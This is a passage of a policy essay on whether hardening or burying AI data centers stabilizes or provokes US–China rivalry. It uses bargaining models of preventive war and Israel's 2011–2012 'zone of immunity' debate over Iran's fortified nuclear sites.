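Hardening is also rarely complete. Mueller argues that an AI industry has so many weak points that protecting some of them may achieve little, since an attacker can target the others. The remaining weak points are bad for the owner but could help stability, because they leave the rival some way to disable a cluster it can no longer bomb. Delaney raises the possibility that China could plant hidden malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the United States afraid to trust its own models with military work.

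How closely hardening an AI project resembles missile defense depends on how much of the threat of sabotage it removes. A missile shield cancels a threat that the other side relies on for its safety, and hardening does the same if the other side relies on sabotage. But a shield also makes striking first more attractive, whereas concrete and better passwords don't help their owner attack anyone. Mueller observes that most measures for protecting AI provide little offensive power. Any danger from a hardened project would come from the AI it protects.

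Fortification can also keep a rival from seeing what that AI is. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters. Rehman expects no equivalent signal when someone first deploys a superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM paper acknowledges, even without deliberate concealment. A rival shut out of a project has to guess how far along it is, and may badly overestimate or underestimate its progress.

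### Whether a rival would fight over it

Governments have occasionally chosen a war they were likely to lose over a peace they found intolerable. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as an example and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might feel similarly. Delaney estimates a 60% chance that China would attack if it expected disempowerment, partly because of distrust. If the United States became too strong, no one could hold it to promises it makes today.

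China would also have strong reasons to hold back. Missile strikes on a civilian company's computers would go far beyond what great powers accept in peacetime, though Delaney notes that cyberattacks are already normal. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than risk nuclear war. The United States has not ruled out using nuclear weapons even in response to a cyberattack.

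*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to explain why a state might be less patient in an AI race than in a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the victim's arsenal, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails to, and *I* the cost of mounting the strike. A state that waits survives, so waiting is worth about zero. Striking is better only if the value of victory exceeds

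(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

Suppose *I* is 10 and *D* is 100. If the strike has a 90% chance of working, it is worthwhile for any victory worth more than about 22. If survivable forces cut that chance to 10%, victory has to be worth more than 1,000, which is the classical argument for silos.

A state that waits in an AI race has no such assurance. The paper assumes that the follower will be dominated in every field if the leader builds AGI and controls it, and ruined along with the leader if the leader loses control. It also assumes that the follower cannot deter the leader by threatening a second strike. Fearon would dispute this, because a follower with nuclear weapons could still use them. The paper's contrast therefore depends on the premise that AI leads are decisive.

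### Why protection might calm the rivalry

Mazarr proposes a strategy of "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects but also make such attacks difficult. He would hide, disperse, harden and actively defend parts of the AI infrastructure, and build in redundancy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. They also want a more resilient AI industry, along with ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They don't present the strategy as a way to win the race or slow it down.

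They first argue that hardening reduces the expected benefit of an attack. Let *L* be the loss a rival expects if the project succeeds, *p* the chance that an attack would prevent that loss, and *C* what the rival would lose by attacking, including through retaliation. Attacking makes sense when *p* × *L* exceeds *C*. Suppose *L* is 100 and *C* is 20. An exposed project with a *p* of 0.9 is worth attacking, because the expected benefit is 90. If hardening reduces *p* to 0.1, the expected benefit falls to 10, which is less than *C*, so even a very worried rival does better to leave the project alone.

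This calculation assumes that the hardening is already finished, so it doesn't apply to a rival deciding what to do while the tunnels are still being built. It also assumes that hardening doesn't change the rival's fears. If the fortified cluster convinced the rival that its owner wanted dominance, and *L* rose to 300, the hardened project would again be worth attacking, because 0.1 × 300 is 30. Hardening discourages an attack only if it reduces the attack's chance of success by a larger factor than it increases *L*.

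A low chance of success also does little to deter an attack that costs almost nothing. Mueller makes this point about deterrence by denial in general, and it matters more for AI than for conventional war because some attacks on AI projects are very cheap. A government might keep trying to hack a well-defended laboratory for years, because each attempt costs little and success would be worth a lot. Physical hardening is more likely to discourage attempts, because a missile strike is expensive and hard to disown.

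Protection might also make the owner less hasty, if fear of sabotage is what causes the haste. A government that expects its rival to sabotage its project has a reason to finish quickly, and perhaps to skip safety tests. If the project is secure, the government can wait. At present, though, the haste probably has other causes. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who contributed to the same collection as Mueller, sees companies already cutting corners because they compete with one another, and protection from sabotage would not change that. Sarah Kreps, another contributor, doubts that slowness is an advantage. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. If she is right, a secure project that moved slowly and in secret would prolong that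 period.

A third benefit of hardening is protection against attackers other than the main rival. *AI Sovereignty* predicts operations against AI that are meant to damage an economy or a single industry, as well as attacks on military systems. Terrorists, criminals and smaller states might attempt such attacks, and if the victim wrongly blamed its main rival, the two could end up in a conflict that neither had started. Both great powers therefore benefit if these attacks become harder to carry out. This argument requires few assumptions about superintelligence, although defenses that stop third parties will often stop the main rival too.

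The most ambitious claim is that if both leading states protect their projects, neither will gain a decisive lead, and the result will resemble two forces of missiles in silos. The nuclear parallel is weakest here. A state that needs 30 surviving missiles to deter an attack is safe with 70, however many its enemy has. AI has no obvious equivalent to that threshold. Each state fears falling too far behind, so its safety depends on the gap between them. Protecting both projects doesn't close that gap and may widen it, because Wildeford and Delaney count theft among the things that could keep China competitive, and strong security would end it. Mutual protection is stabilizing if the two sides are roughly level and likely to stay so, but if one is pulling away, it protects that side's lead.

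### Deterrence, parity and dominance

Much of the disagreement comes from treating all AI projects alike. The effect of hardening depends on whether a project supports an existing nuclear deterrent, keeps its owner level with a rival, or is meant to give its owner dominance.

An AI system that supports a deterrent might check warnings of an attack, route orders to submarines or help mobile missiles avoid detection. Rehman reports an estimate that American nuclear command and control consists of more than 250 separate systems with varying degrees of automation. Hardening the computers that a deterrent depends on is much like hardening its communications. It makes retaliation more certain and gives leaders more time to decide, without reducing either side's ability to retaliate. Leaving those computers exposed would be dangerous, since an attack on them could look like the start of a nuclear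 first strike. But an AI that is good at hiding submarines will probably learn a lot about finding them, and if its owner uses it to find the other side's submarines, hardening it protects a threat to the other side's deterrent.

A project that sustains parity keeps a state from falling behind. None of the four premises counts for much against such a project, because it creates no decisive lead to fear. Protecting it may even reassure the rival indirectly, since a state confident of keeping up has less reason to attack anyone else's project. A bunker would therefore be fairly harmless around the trailing state's cluster but worrying around the leader's, and a rule that treated both alike would affect them differently.

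The destabilizing argument is strongest when a project seeks dominance. A government might, for example, put thousands of AI systems to work designing their successors, behind defenses that no other state can penetrate. If the premise about decisive leads is correct, this is more threatening than a missile shield, because a shield only weakens retaliation, while this project might eventually prevent it. The defenses also protect the project from anyone who wants to stop it for safety reasons. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that even a state's allies would be gravely concerned about such a recursion, because they too would be in danger if the state lost control of it. The stabilizing argument is weak here because it assumes that the project's survival is good for everyone.

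One cluster can serve all three purposes. It can run nuclear warning software in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon, with no change visible from above. *AI Sovereignty* notes that Cold War planners could keep lists of aircraft, airfields and silos. A silo could not become a missile shield between inspections. A government might also change its mind. An effort to keep up could become a bid for dominance after one unexpected success, when the project's defenses would already be in place.

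Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are so similar and so intermixed that an inspector would have to see a country's commercial and military secrets to tell them apart. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to have distinct hardware or other technical markers. This might help outsiders recognize an AI system that supports a nuclear force. It would be less help in distinguishing parity from dominance, because automated AI research, the most plausible route to a decisive lead, is also ordinary commercial research.

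### What the authors and their critics recommend

Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against fortifying their AI projects. If a state does so anyway, refuses to negotiate and ignores a series of smaller acts of sabotage, they think other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object that threatening sabotage is coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is a form of self-defense. Their reply is persuasive when a project seeks dominance, but a government trying to keep up, or to protect its nuclear command, could fairly say that it had done nothing others needed to defend themselves against.

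Rehman and his colleagues fear that MAIM would produce the nervousness that survivable forces once eased. Each side would watch the other's AI work with near-paranoid attention, which could lead to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase Mazarr quotes from their critique. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs are dangers of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because MAIM calls for states to remain exposed, and a state that knows its own project is exposed has less time to find out whether an alarming report about its rival is correct.

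Abecassis is more worried that sabotage will prove too weak. Because it only causes delay, he expects states that want to deter a determined rival to start threatening things unrelated to AI, and so to move from denial to punishment. He also thinks a recursion might be over too quickly for rivals to notice and respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. The length affects how much hardening matters, because defenses only have to hold until the recursion ends. If that takes two weeks, a modest bunker could be as good as a deep one, but over two years the owner would have to keep out every kind of attack. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place, before anyone has a cluster worth protecting.

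Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States refuses to be deterred. It would promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, harden them, and make it hard for an enemy to tell how advanced they were or where to strike. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreements on red lines and escalation. They treat hardening as a form of deterrence by denial, directed at the state that threatens sabotage.

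In Delaney's later review, advice on hardening depends on the outcome one wants. Readers who prefer MAIM to an American race should favor building data centers in remote places, away from critical infrastructure, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They should also oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, intended to resist the most capable states, because a rival that can hack a project has less need to bomb it. Those who prefer an American race should want the opposite. They should harden data centers in advance, invest in training across many sites, and commit the United States to severe retaliation, while trying to convince China that the United States will not use its advantage to crush it.

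Choosing between these outcomes requires judgments beyond the effects of hardening, including how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to learn to control superintelligence without extra time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China. Hardening also changes Delaney's forecast. The last step in it is a 60% chance that the United States would back down once China attacked, and he lists hardened underground data centers among the reasons it might not. If hardening halved that figure to 30%, his overall estimate that threats or attacks would hold back American AI would fall from about 25% to about 13%. It would probably fall further, because he also thinks China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

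Delaney names a few policies that make sense whichever outcome one prefers, such as research on verification and on controlling AI, but hardening is not among them. Mueller finds protective measures clearly attractive because most threaten nobody, though he concedes that a state "cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure". They differ because Mueller considers what the defenses could do to a rival, while Delaney also considers what the protected project might become.

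## Why a rival may strike before hardening is finished

Mueller's case for hardening concerns projects that are already hard to disable. While the owner is still building the defenses, its rival can attack and may know that it soon won't be able to. Ehud Barak argued along these lines when he warned that Iran's nuclear program was approaching a "zone of immunity" from Israeli attack. The same reasoning applies to any project that will become safe from attack at a foreseeable date.

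### The promise a rising state cannot make

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should almost always be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. Wildeford and Delaney reconstruct MAIM as the hope that the United States and China will reach such a settlement by agreeing to develop AI more slowly, since a war would be worse for both. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains that states may fail to reach a settlement even when they can all see it, because a rising state cannot commit itself to keeping the deal. Whatever it promises today, it will be able to demand more once it is stronger, and its weakened rival will have to give way.

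This differs from ordinary distrust because in Fearon's model each government understands the other's motives perfectly, they agree about who is stronger, and neither wants war for its own sake. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect anyone to attack it. Similarly, a Chinese government that didn't expect an American invasion might still strike an American cluster if it believed that, once the United States had superintelligence, China would have to accept American terms on Taiwan, trade and its own weapons.

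Fearon's main example is 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, which would have let Russia push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise, so there was no point in offering it. Fearon thinks this problem made German leaders more willing to risk war, though he doesn't think it produced the First World War by itself.

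Powell (2006) showed that bargaining breaks down when power shifts quickly and by a large amount relative to what a war would destroy. Suppose two states divide benefits worth 1 a year. The leader would win a war this year with probability 0.5, and from next year onward with probability 0.9. A war would cut those benefits by 20%, to 0.8 a year. If the trailing state fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 a year. If it waits, the leader can offer it at most the full 1 this year. From next year, the leader could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year by fighting and won't settle for less, which leaves the trailing state at most 0.28 a year. Over any period longer than six years, the trailing state does better by fighting now.

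If the war destroyed 30% instead, the trailing state would get 0.35 a year by fighting now and at least 0.37 by waiting, so it would keep the peace. It would also keep the peace if the leader's chance of winning rose by only 0.04 a year for ten years. The leader could then compensate the trailing state each year, because each year's shift would be much smaller than the losses from a war.

Hardening shifts the balance of power suddenly. A cluster stays about equally exposed until it moves underground, and then the rival's chance of disabling it drops within weeks. The leader cannot credibly promise to behave afterward as if its rival could still stop it. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's analysis to AI and likewise treats commitment problems as a bigger danger than misjudging the other side's strength or resolve.

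### Watching a program that may be hidden

Fearon assumed that both sides could see the shift coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investments, which a state can often hide. If a rival can observe the investment perfectly, peace holds, because the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it. If the rival may miss it, the state is tempted to finish in secret and reveal the investment only once it is complete. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence, even when the other country has not begun hardening, because it cannot rule out hidden work.

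A rival that can observe some of a program has reason to wait before attacking. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) models one state that has a new weapon and another that is trying to acquire it, with a chance of success that rises over time. If the first state attacks early, it may fight an unnecessary war, since the program could take many more years. It therefore waits until success looks near, and accepts some risk that the program will succeed before it attacks. Bas and Coe think this helps explain why the United States did nothing to stop the Soviet bomb, which American leaders expected to take much longer than it did.

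A state watched by a rival has good reason to hide its progress. A rival that could see everything would attack just before completion, when the case for attacking is strongest. If it had no information, it would have to spread its guesses about the completion date over many years, and no single year might look urgent enough for a war. Bas and Coe's later paper, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), traces surprise acquisitions of weapons, crises over suspected progress and possibly mistaken preventive wars to chance, both in how fast a program advances and in when the other state finds out.

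In these models, a rival watching an AI project can wait for better evidence because it will still be able to attack later. Hardening adds a second deadline, since a bunker may make an attack impossible while the program inside is still years from success. The rival then has to act on poor evidence or not at all. Secrecy that would have protected an exposed project can therefore make a strike on a partly hardened one more likely.

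### A model of the closing window

In a simple model with invented numbers, a rival thinks there is a 0.3 chance that an AI project is dangerous. The rival would lose 100 from a dangerous project and nothing from a harmless one. If it strikes, it loses 20 whether or not the project is dangerous. The strike succeeds with probability 0.8 before hardening and 0.2 afterward. Payoffs are measured relative to never attacking.

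If the rival strikes now, without knowing which kind of project it is hitting, it expects to gain 0.3 × 80 − 20 = 4, so the strike is barely worthwhile.

Now suppose the project will stay exposed and the rival will learn whether it is dangerous before any harm is done. The rival can wait and strike only if the project is dangerous, which has an expected value of 0.3 × (80 − 20) = 18. It therefore waits, since 18 is much better than the 4 it would expect from striking now. The difference comes from the 70% chance that the project is harmless, in which case waiting saves the rival from losing 20 on a needless strike.

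If hardening will finish before the rival learns whether the project is dangerous, the rival gains nothing by waiting. Even if it later learns that the project is dangerous, a strike would prevent an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20 but cause the rival a loss of 20. Striking now has an expected value of 4 and waiting has an expected value of 0, so the rival strikes now.

If hardening is already complete, a blind strike yields 0.3 × 20 − 20 = −14, and the rival leaves the project alone.

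| State of the project | Rival's best choice | Gain to the rival | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed and will stay so | Wait, then strike only if dangerous | 18 | 30% |
| Exposed, but hardening will finish first | Strike now | 4 | 100% |
| Already hardened | Leave it alone | 0 | 0% |

The transition is therefore more dangerous than the period before or after it, and seven in ten of the attacks it provokes would hit harmless projects. An owner could provoke an attack without doing anything aggressive, for example by starting to dig because it was worried about terrorists.

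A blind strike is worthwhile only if 80 times the chance of danger exceeds 20, so a rival that puts this chance below 0.25 never strikes blind. Rivals probably put it that low for most data centers today, including underground ones. The closing window matters when the owner starts building while its rival is already suspicious, or when the digging makes the rival suspicious.

### Changing the assumptions

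The rival will seldom know whether hardening will finish before it learns whether the project is dangerous. If a moderately suspicious rival thinks there is a probability *h* that hardening will finish first, waiting is worth 18 × (1 − *h*) and striking now is worth 4, so it strikes only when *h* exceeds about 0.78. A more frightened rival, which thinks the project has an even chance of being dangerous, will accept less risk of being too late. For it, striking now is worth 20 and waiting is worth 30 × (1 − *h*), so it strikes once *h* passes one-third.

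An owner that could harden its project overnight or in secret would avoid the dangerous period, because its rival would learn of the hardening only after it was finished. But a rival that knows this is possible has to assign some value of *h* to every exposed project, including those whose owners plan no hardening. With a 0.3 chance of danger, even a strong suspicion of hardening might not be enough to make the rival attack, but with a 0.5 chance, it might strike a project where no hardening had begun. The observability problem that AI Frontiers describes also raises *h*, because it delays the rival in learning what it is dealing with.

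Cyber hardening comes close to the overnight case. Engineers can fix a software flaw or replace stolen passwords in an afternoon, and an intelligence service with hidden access to a project may have no warning that it is about to lose it. Sabotage through such access also brings the attacker much smaller losses than an air strike. Suppose the rival loses 2 by attempting covert sabotage, which succeeds with probability 0.3, and better security would make it useless. Sabotaging now is worth 0.3 × 30 − 2 = 7, while waiting is worth 8.4 if the access lasts. A one-in-six chance of losing the access is enough to make the rival act. The prospect of hardening may therefore lead to a burst of sabotage long before it leads to a bombing raid. The project's owner might tolerate the sabotage, or might take it for the first stage of a larger attack.

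Partial hardening is much less provocative. If the finished defenses cut the strike's chance of success to 0.5 instead of 0.2, the rival can still attack later if it finds that the project is dangerous. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × (50 − 20) = 9, compared with 4 for attacking now, so the rival waits. In this example, it attacks early only if it expects the finished defenses to cut the chance of success below one in three. A government that announces an impregnable bunker and then builds a mediocre one therefore risks provoking an early attack without gaining strong protection.

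The threat of retaliation has a large effect because the blind strike was barely worthwhile without it. If the owner's threats raise the expected cost of attacking from 20 to 25, the rival would lose 1 by striking blind, so it no longer does. It would still attack an exposed project that it knew to be dangerous, unless the cost reached 80. Modest threats may therefore be enough to prevent a strike during construction, even if no believable threat could protect a project that the rival was sure would be ruinous. Such threats work best against missile strikes and worst against sabotage that the owner can't trace.

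The model overstates the value of a strike in one respect, because it assumes that a successful strike ends the project permanently. If a strike only delays the project and so prevents half the loss, a blind strike is worth 0.3 × 40 − 20 = −8. Bas and Coe note that a state could attack repeatedly, but the owner would probably rebuild somewhere deeper, and the attacker would again have limited time to strike before each new site was hardened.

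### Bargains that would buy time

In the basic example the rival gains only 4 by striking, so a concession worth 5 ought to be enough to stop it. The owner would surely concede that much to keep its project. But if the owner makes the concession before the bunker is finished, the rival can accept it and strike anyway. If the owner promises to make it afterward, it will have no reason to keep the promise once the bunker is finished. Making the concession in stages doesn't solve this, because striking is still worth 4 to the rival on the last day of construction. The two governments would need a third party to hold the concession in escrow, or a continuing arrangement that neither would want to lose.

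A larger shift in power requires larger concessions to the rival. Fearon observes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack. Bas and Coe doubt that this can work for a highly consequential technology. The concessions would have to be large enough to threaten the survival of the state making them, and after each one the rival would still expect to lose from the new technology and ask for more.

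The owner could instead stop digging until the rival knows more. In the model, this raises the rival's gain from 4 to 18, and it doesn't expose a harmless project to attack, because the rival will wait to learn whether the project is dangerous. An owner with a dangerous project has more reason to refuse. The rival would also have to verify the pause, because assurances alone would be worthless. Bas and Coe explain that a state will describe its progress as slow whether or not it is, so its rival learns nothing from what it says. Comprehensive inspections can be informative, and a state making slow progress may want them to prevent an attack, while one making rapid progress will put them off.

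Timing also affects what the parties can agree on. Bas and Coe find that deals to stop nuclear programs are most likely when a program is rudimentary or when others believe it is close to success, and unlikely in between. Late deals have to be more generous because the state has more to give up. A state that expects a generous late offer will refuse a modest early one and keep building. If the same holds for bunkers, an owner might start a tunnel just to bargain over it before it is finished. This would be dangerous because the best offer would come just before completion, when the rival's reason to strike is also strongest.

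A more technical approach would let the rival keep its leverage after the cluster moves underground. In *Part III* of their report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove how the chip is being used or enforce rules on its use. In the simplest version of their "mutual veto", each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing through an operating license. They would not expect anyone to use the veto regularly, but it would give lagging states leverage to ask the leader to slow down or share its technology. The license would work just as well under 80 meters of rock, so burying the cluster would not end the rival's chance to disable it.

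Aarne and Petrie also consider weaker guarantees. States could cap the computing power used for training, but better algorithms would keep raising what a given amount of computing can do. A leading state would prefer to promise only that it won't develop technology that undermines other countries' nuclear deterrents. Aarne and Petrie point out that by the time an unforeseen technology of that kind appeared, the lagging state would be at a massive disadvantage and in a poor position to object. This is another instance of Fearon's problem, so they expect lagging states to press for stronger guarantees early, while those states still have military and economic leverage.

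None of this is available yet. Both blocs would have to trust the chip's design, oversee its manufacture and account for existing chips that lack the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie worry about owners secretly tampering with the devices, and a sealed cavern would make tampering easier to hide.

### How long a project would be exposed

The danger of the transition depends partly on how long it lasts. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang estimate that burying a data center takes three to five times as long as building a normal one. They also expect problems with cost, cooling and later expansion, and note that rivals could sabotage the site during construction.

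Ordinary construction has become very fast. The developer Crusoe broke ground on a campus in Abilene, Texas, in June 2024, and OpenAI was using its first buildings by September 2025. Multiplying those 15 months by three to five gives roughly four to six years for a buried equivalent. Elon Musk's company xAI said it took 122 days in 2024 to set up a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis, but it started with an empty factory, so most of its work was installing equipment. Applying the same multiplier to that project would give 12 to 20 months, which is hard to believe for a new cavern.

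Digging and installation are therefore better estimated separately. Excavation is the slow part. Once a cavern exists, workers may be able to fill it with chips, cables and pumps almost as quickly as they would fill a factory. The American command center in Cheyenne Mountain took about five years to build, from 1961 to 1966, and covers about 5 acres. Crusoe planned about 4 million square feet (92 acres) of buildings at Abilene for 1.2 gigawatts of power. Modern crews can dig from several tunnels at once, and denser equipment would need less floor space. Even so, a new cavern for a cluster of that size would be far larger than the one at Cheyenne Mountain, so five years seems optimistic.

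An owner with a suitable mine could skip much of this. The Lefdal data center in Norway opened in 2017 in a former olivine mine and uses cold water from the nearby fjord. Rostelecom's talks with Nornickel suggest that Russia may be considering something similar. A government that already had a dry, stable mine near a large power supply might finish in a year or two, leaving its rival much less time to notice the project and decide whether to strike. The three-to-five-times estimate is therefore plausible for a new excavation but too high as a general rule.

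The need for cooling affects how long burial takes and also limits how well it protects a cluster. Almost all the electricity a cluster uses turns into heat. Removing one gigawatt of heat with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius takes about 24 cubic meters of water per second, the flow of a small river. The pipes, pumps and power lines have to reach the surface somewhere, and a rival that can no longer hit the chips can hit those instead. Repairs might take weeks or months rather than years, so threatening this equipment is weaker than threatening to destroy the cluster. It may still give the rival enough confidence to wait, as in the example of partial hardening.

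Expansion is a bigger problem for a hardened AI project than for a hardened command post. A command bunker stays useful for decades, but a frontier cluster can become outdated in a few years. xAI doubled the size of its Memphis cluster within about three months of finishing it. If leading projects keep growing like this, a cavern designed at the start of a five-year excavation could be too small when it opens. The owner would then have to train its best models above ground or start digging again, and the rival would still have at least some opportunity to strike before hardening is finished.

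During construction, a rival could also interfere without starting a war, for example by bribing a contractor, delaying a shipment of transformers or hiding a flaw in the cooling controls. Such a flaw, like any other remaining weak point, could make the rival more willing to wait.

Owners cannot easily shorten the period of exposure by adding protection at the last minute. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that security "can't be bolted on later", that essential infrastructure has lead times measured in years, and that a secure national project would need a new data center. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) similarly warns that today's investments could create dependencies that are costly or impossible to reverse. Yet there is pressure to build quickly. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and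 Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. A government that agreed would be reluctant to spend five years building a tunnel first.

The most likely compromise is to keep training above ground while crews dig the cavern. An empty cavern is a poor target because destroying it would delay the owner but leave its chips and models intact. The rival can watch the excavation for years and lose little by waiting, so the danger of a strike is greatest near the end, when the owner is about to move its equipment inside. That leaves time to negotiate, provided the rival can see roughly when the move will happen.

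A sudden advance in AI could remove that time. If an intelligence recursion began tomorrow and lasted a year, which is within the range Hendrycks and Khoja cite, any new cavern would be finished too late to protect it, so only existing ones would matter.

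## Israel's "zone of immunity" argument and Iran's buried sites

In November 2011 Ehud Barak, then Israel's defense minister, told CNN that in "probably three quarters" of a year nobody would be able to do anything practical about Iran's nuclear program. He based this deadline on Iran's dispersal and fortification of the program, not on a prediction that it would have a bomb by then. Iran was deliberately entering what he called a zone of immunity by building in redundancy and spreading its work over more sites "with many more hidden elements", in the wording of an advance transcript quoted in The Forward's *Iran Only Year Away From Bomb*.

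When the interviewer pressed Barak for a date, he said it might be two or three quarters, but not two or three years. Three quarters from the interview was August 2012. Makovsky (2011), in *Israel's Closing Window to Strike Iran*, thought the interview was the first time an Israeli official had tied the deadline to the technical limits of an attack. Makovsky worked for the Washington Institute, a think tank with a pro-Israel reputation.

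### The premises

Barak explained his reasoning in speeches and interviews over the next few years, and in a 2018 memoir that Tablet excerpted. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Iran's leaders want a bomb but will not order one until their facilities are safe from attack.
2. Each new site, centrifuge and layer of rock shortens the delay that an Israeli strike could cause.
3. At some point the delay becomes too short to justify the risks of a strike.
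4. After that only the United States could stop Iran, and Israel cannot be sure that it would.
5. A nuclear-armed Iran would be worse for Israel than the consequences of attacking.

If all five premises are true, Israel has to decide before the point described in the third, whether or not Iran has decided to build a weapon.

American officials rejected the first premise, or at least refused to act on it. They believed that only Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, could order a bomb, that he had not done so, and that he would weigh the costs and benefits first. Barak agreed in 2012 that Khamenei had given no order, but said he preferred to accumulate centrifuges, sites and "better protection" until Israel might be unable to carry out a surgical strike. Zenko, in *Would We Know if Iran Decides to Build a Bomb?*, pointed out that accepting this view would remove the one clear red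 line that American intelligence had. Any attack would then target a capability that might someday lead to a weapon, rather than a weapons program. The premise is also very hard to test, because it treats the absence of a bomb program as part of the plan. The tunnels don't settle the question, since a government that wanted only the option of a bomb, or feared for its enrichment plants, would have dug them too.

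In his memoir, Barak defines the zone as the point at which the damage Israel could do, and the delay it could cause, would be too small to be worth the operational, political and diplomatic risks. Whether Iran has entered the zone therefore depends on how much Israeli leaders value delay, as well as on how deep the tunnels are. At a 2017 event, transcribed in Brookings' *Before sunset* (2017), he said that an early strike might have set Iran back about three years technically, and perhaps five in practice. By the last year in which Israel considered attacking, he thought the technical delay had fallen to between six months and a year, or about two years in practice. Some ministers put the delay at no more than nine months.

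Barak expected the practical delay to be longer because a country that had just been bombed would hesitate before rebuilding. His memoir suggests that Iran might even have given up altogether, knowing that Israel could attack again. But this deterrent effect depends on Israel still being able to attack, so Iran would have much less reason to hesitate if it rebuilt under a mountain.

In an interview carried by Jewish Business News (2017), Barak compared Iran's nuclear program to a train slowly entering a tunnel, with each car that disappears making an attack less effective. In this picture the odds of success decline gradually, whereas the closing-window model assumed they collapse on a single date. Waiting another month reduces the attacker's chances only a little, so there is always a case for waiting, and nobody can say for certain when the last good moment to attack has passed.

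His deadline kept moving. According to his memoir, Israel expected in late 2010 that the zone would begin late in 2012. On CNN he implied August of that year. By November 2012 he was saying "next spring or early summer", according to an advocacy blog in The Jewish Press (2012).

Barak also had a reason to name an early date. Makovsky thought Barak and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had probably started the public debate to win tougher sanctions on Iran. By late January 2012 the United States had passed sanctions on Iran's central bank and the European Union had agreed to stop buying Iranian oil, though both were also responding to an alarming report from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors. Makovsky added that Israeli officials had stopped discussing Iraq's Osirak reactor with Washington in the months before they bombed it in 1981. Public talk of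 a deadline may therefore be a bargaining tactic rather than a sign that a government is preparing to attack.

### Why Washington had a later deadline

Barak had said on CNN that "no one" would be able to act, which was wrong, and he later narrowed the claim to Israel. According to his memoir, by 2012 the United States had precise heavy bombs and stealth aircraft that Israel lacked, and could set Iran's program back by years within a few hours. He told the Brookings audience in 2017 that the Americans could strike then, in four years' time, or "even in ages from now". Iran could therefore be almost immune to one attacker and fully exposed to another. The same would be true of an AI cluster with several worried rivals, and the rival with the weakest weapons would have the earliest deadline for attacking.

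Barak told Globes that the American and Israeli governments agreed on the need to stop Iran but differed on "how fast the clock is ticking". He told President Obama in 2012 that a nuclear Iran would be one more nuclear state for the United States but could threaten Israel's existence. Obama thought an attack would be premature and would damage the coalition he had assembled to pressure Iran economically.

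Obama asked Barak to imagine facing a school bully. Barak could give the bully a black eye in the morning, or wait until the afternoon for a bigger friend who could knock him out. Barak replied that by the afternoon Israel would not even be able to give the bully a black eye, and that it could not be sure the friend would come. He said he believed Obama was sincere, but that "there are no future contracts in statesmanship", because a president would have to decide based on American interests and the situation at the time. This report has only Barak's account of the conversation, which presents him favorably.

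This is Fearon's commitment problem again, but between allies. Israel was afraid to wait partly because its friend could not bind itself to act.

The closing-window model can show how confident Israel must be in the United States for waiting to be better than attacking now. Suppose Israel will soon be unable to strike effectively, while the United States will keep a 0.8 chance of success and will know by then whether Iran is dangerous. Israel still loses 20 if either country attacks, because Iran would retaliate against it in both cases. For a moderately worried government, attacking now is worth 4 and waiting is worth 18 multiplied by the probability that the United States would strike, so it should wait if it puts that probability above about 22%. For a government that sees an even chance that Iran is dangerous, attacking now is worth 20 and waiting is worth 30 multiplied by the probability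 of an American strike, so it needs to be about 67% sure of its ally.

Barak was closer to the second government. He also believed, from his contacts in the administration, that an American strike was extremely unlikely. Given those beliefs, he had good reason to want to strike early, but a colleague who feared Iran a little less or trusted Washington a little more had good reason to oppose him.

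### Why Israel held back in 2012

In recordings that a television channel aired in August 2015, Barak said that he, Netanyahu and Foreign Minister Avigdor Lieberman had sought an attack on Iran between 2010 and 2012 and had failed three times (Ynet's *Barak* (2015)). His memoir gives more detail, but in it he is defending his own side of the argument.

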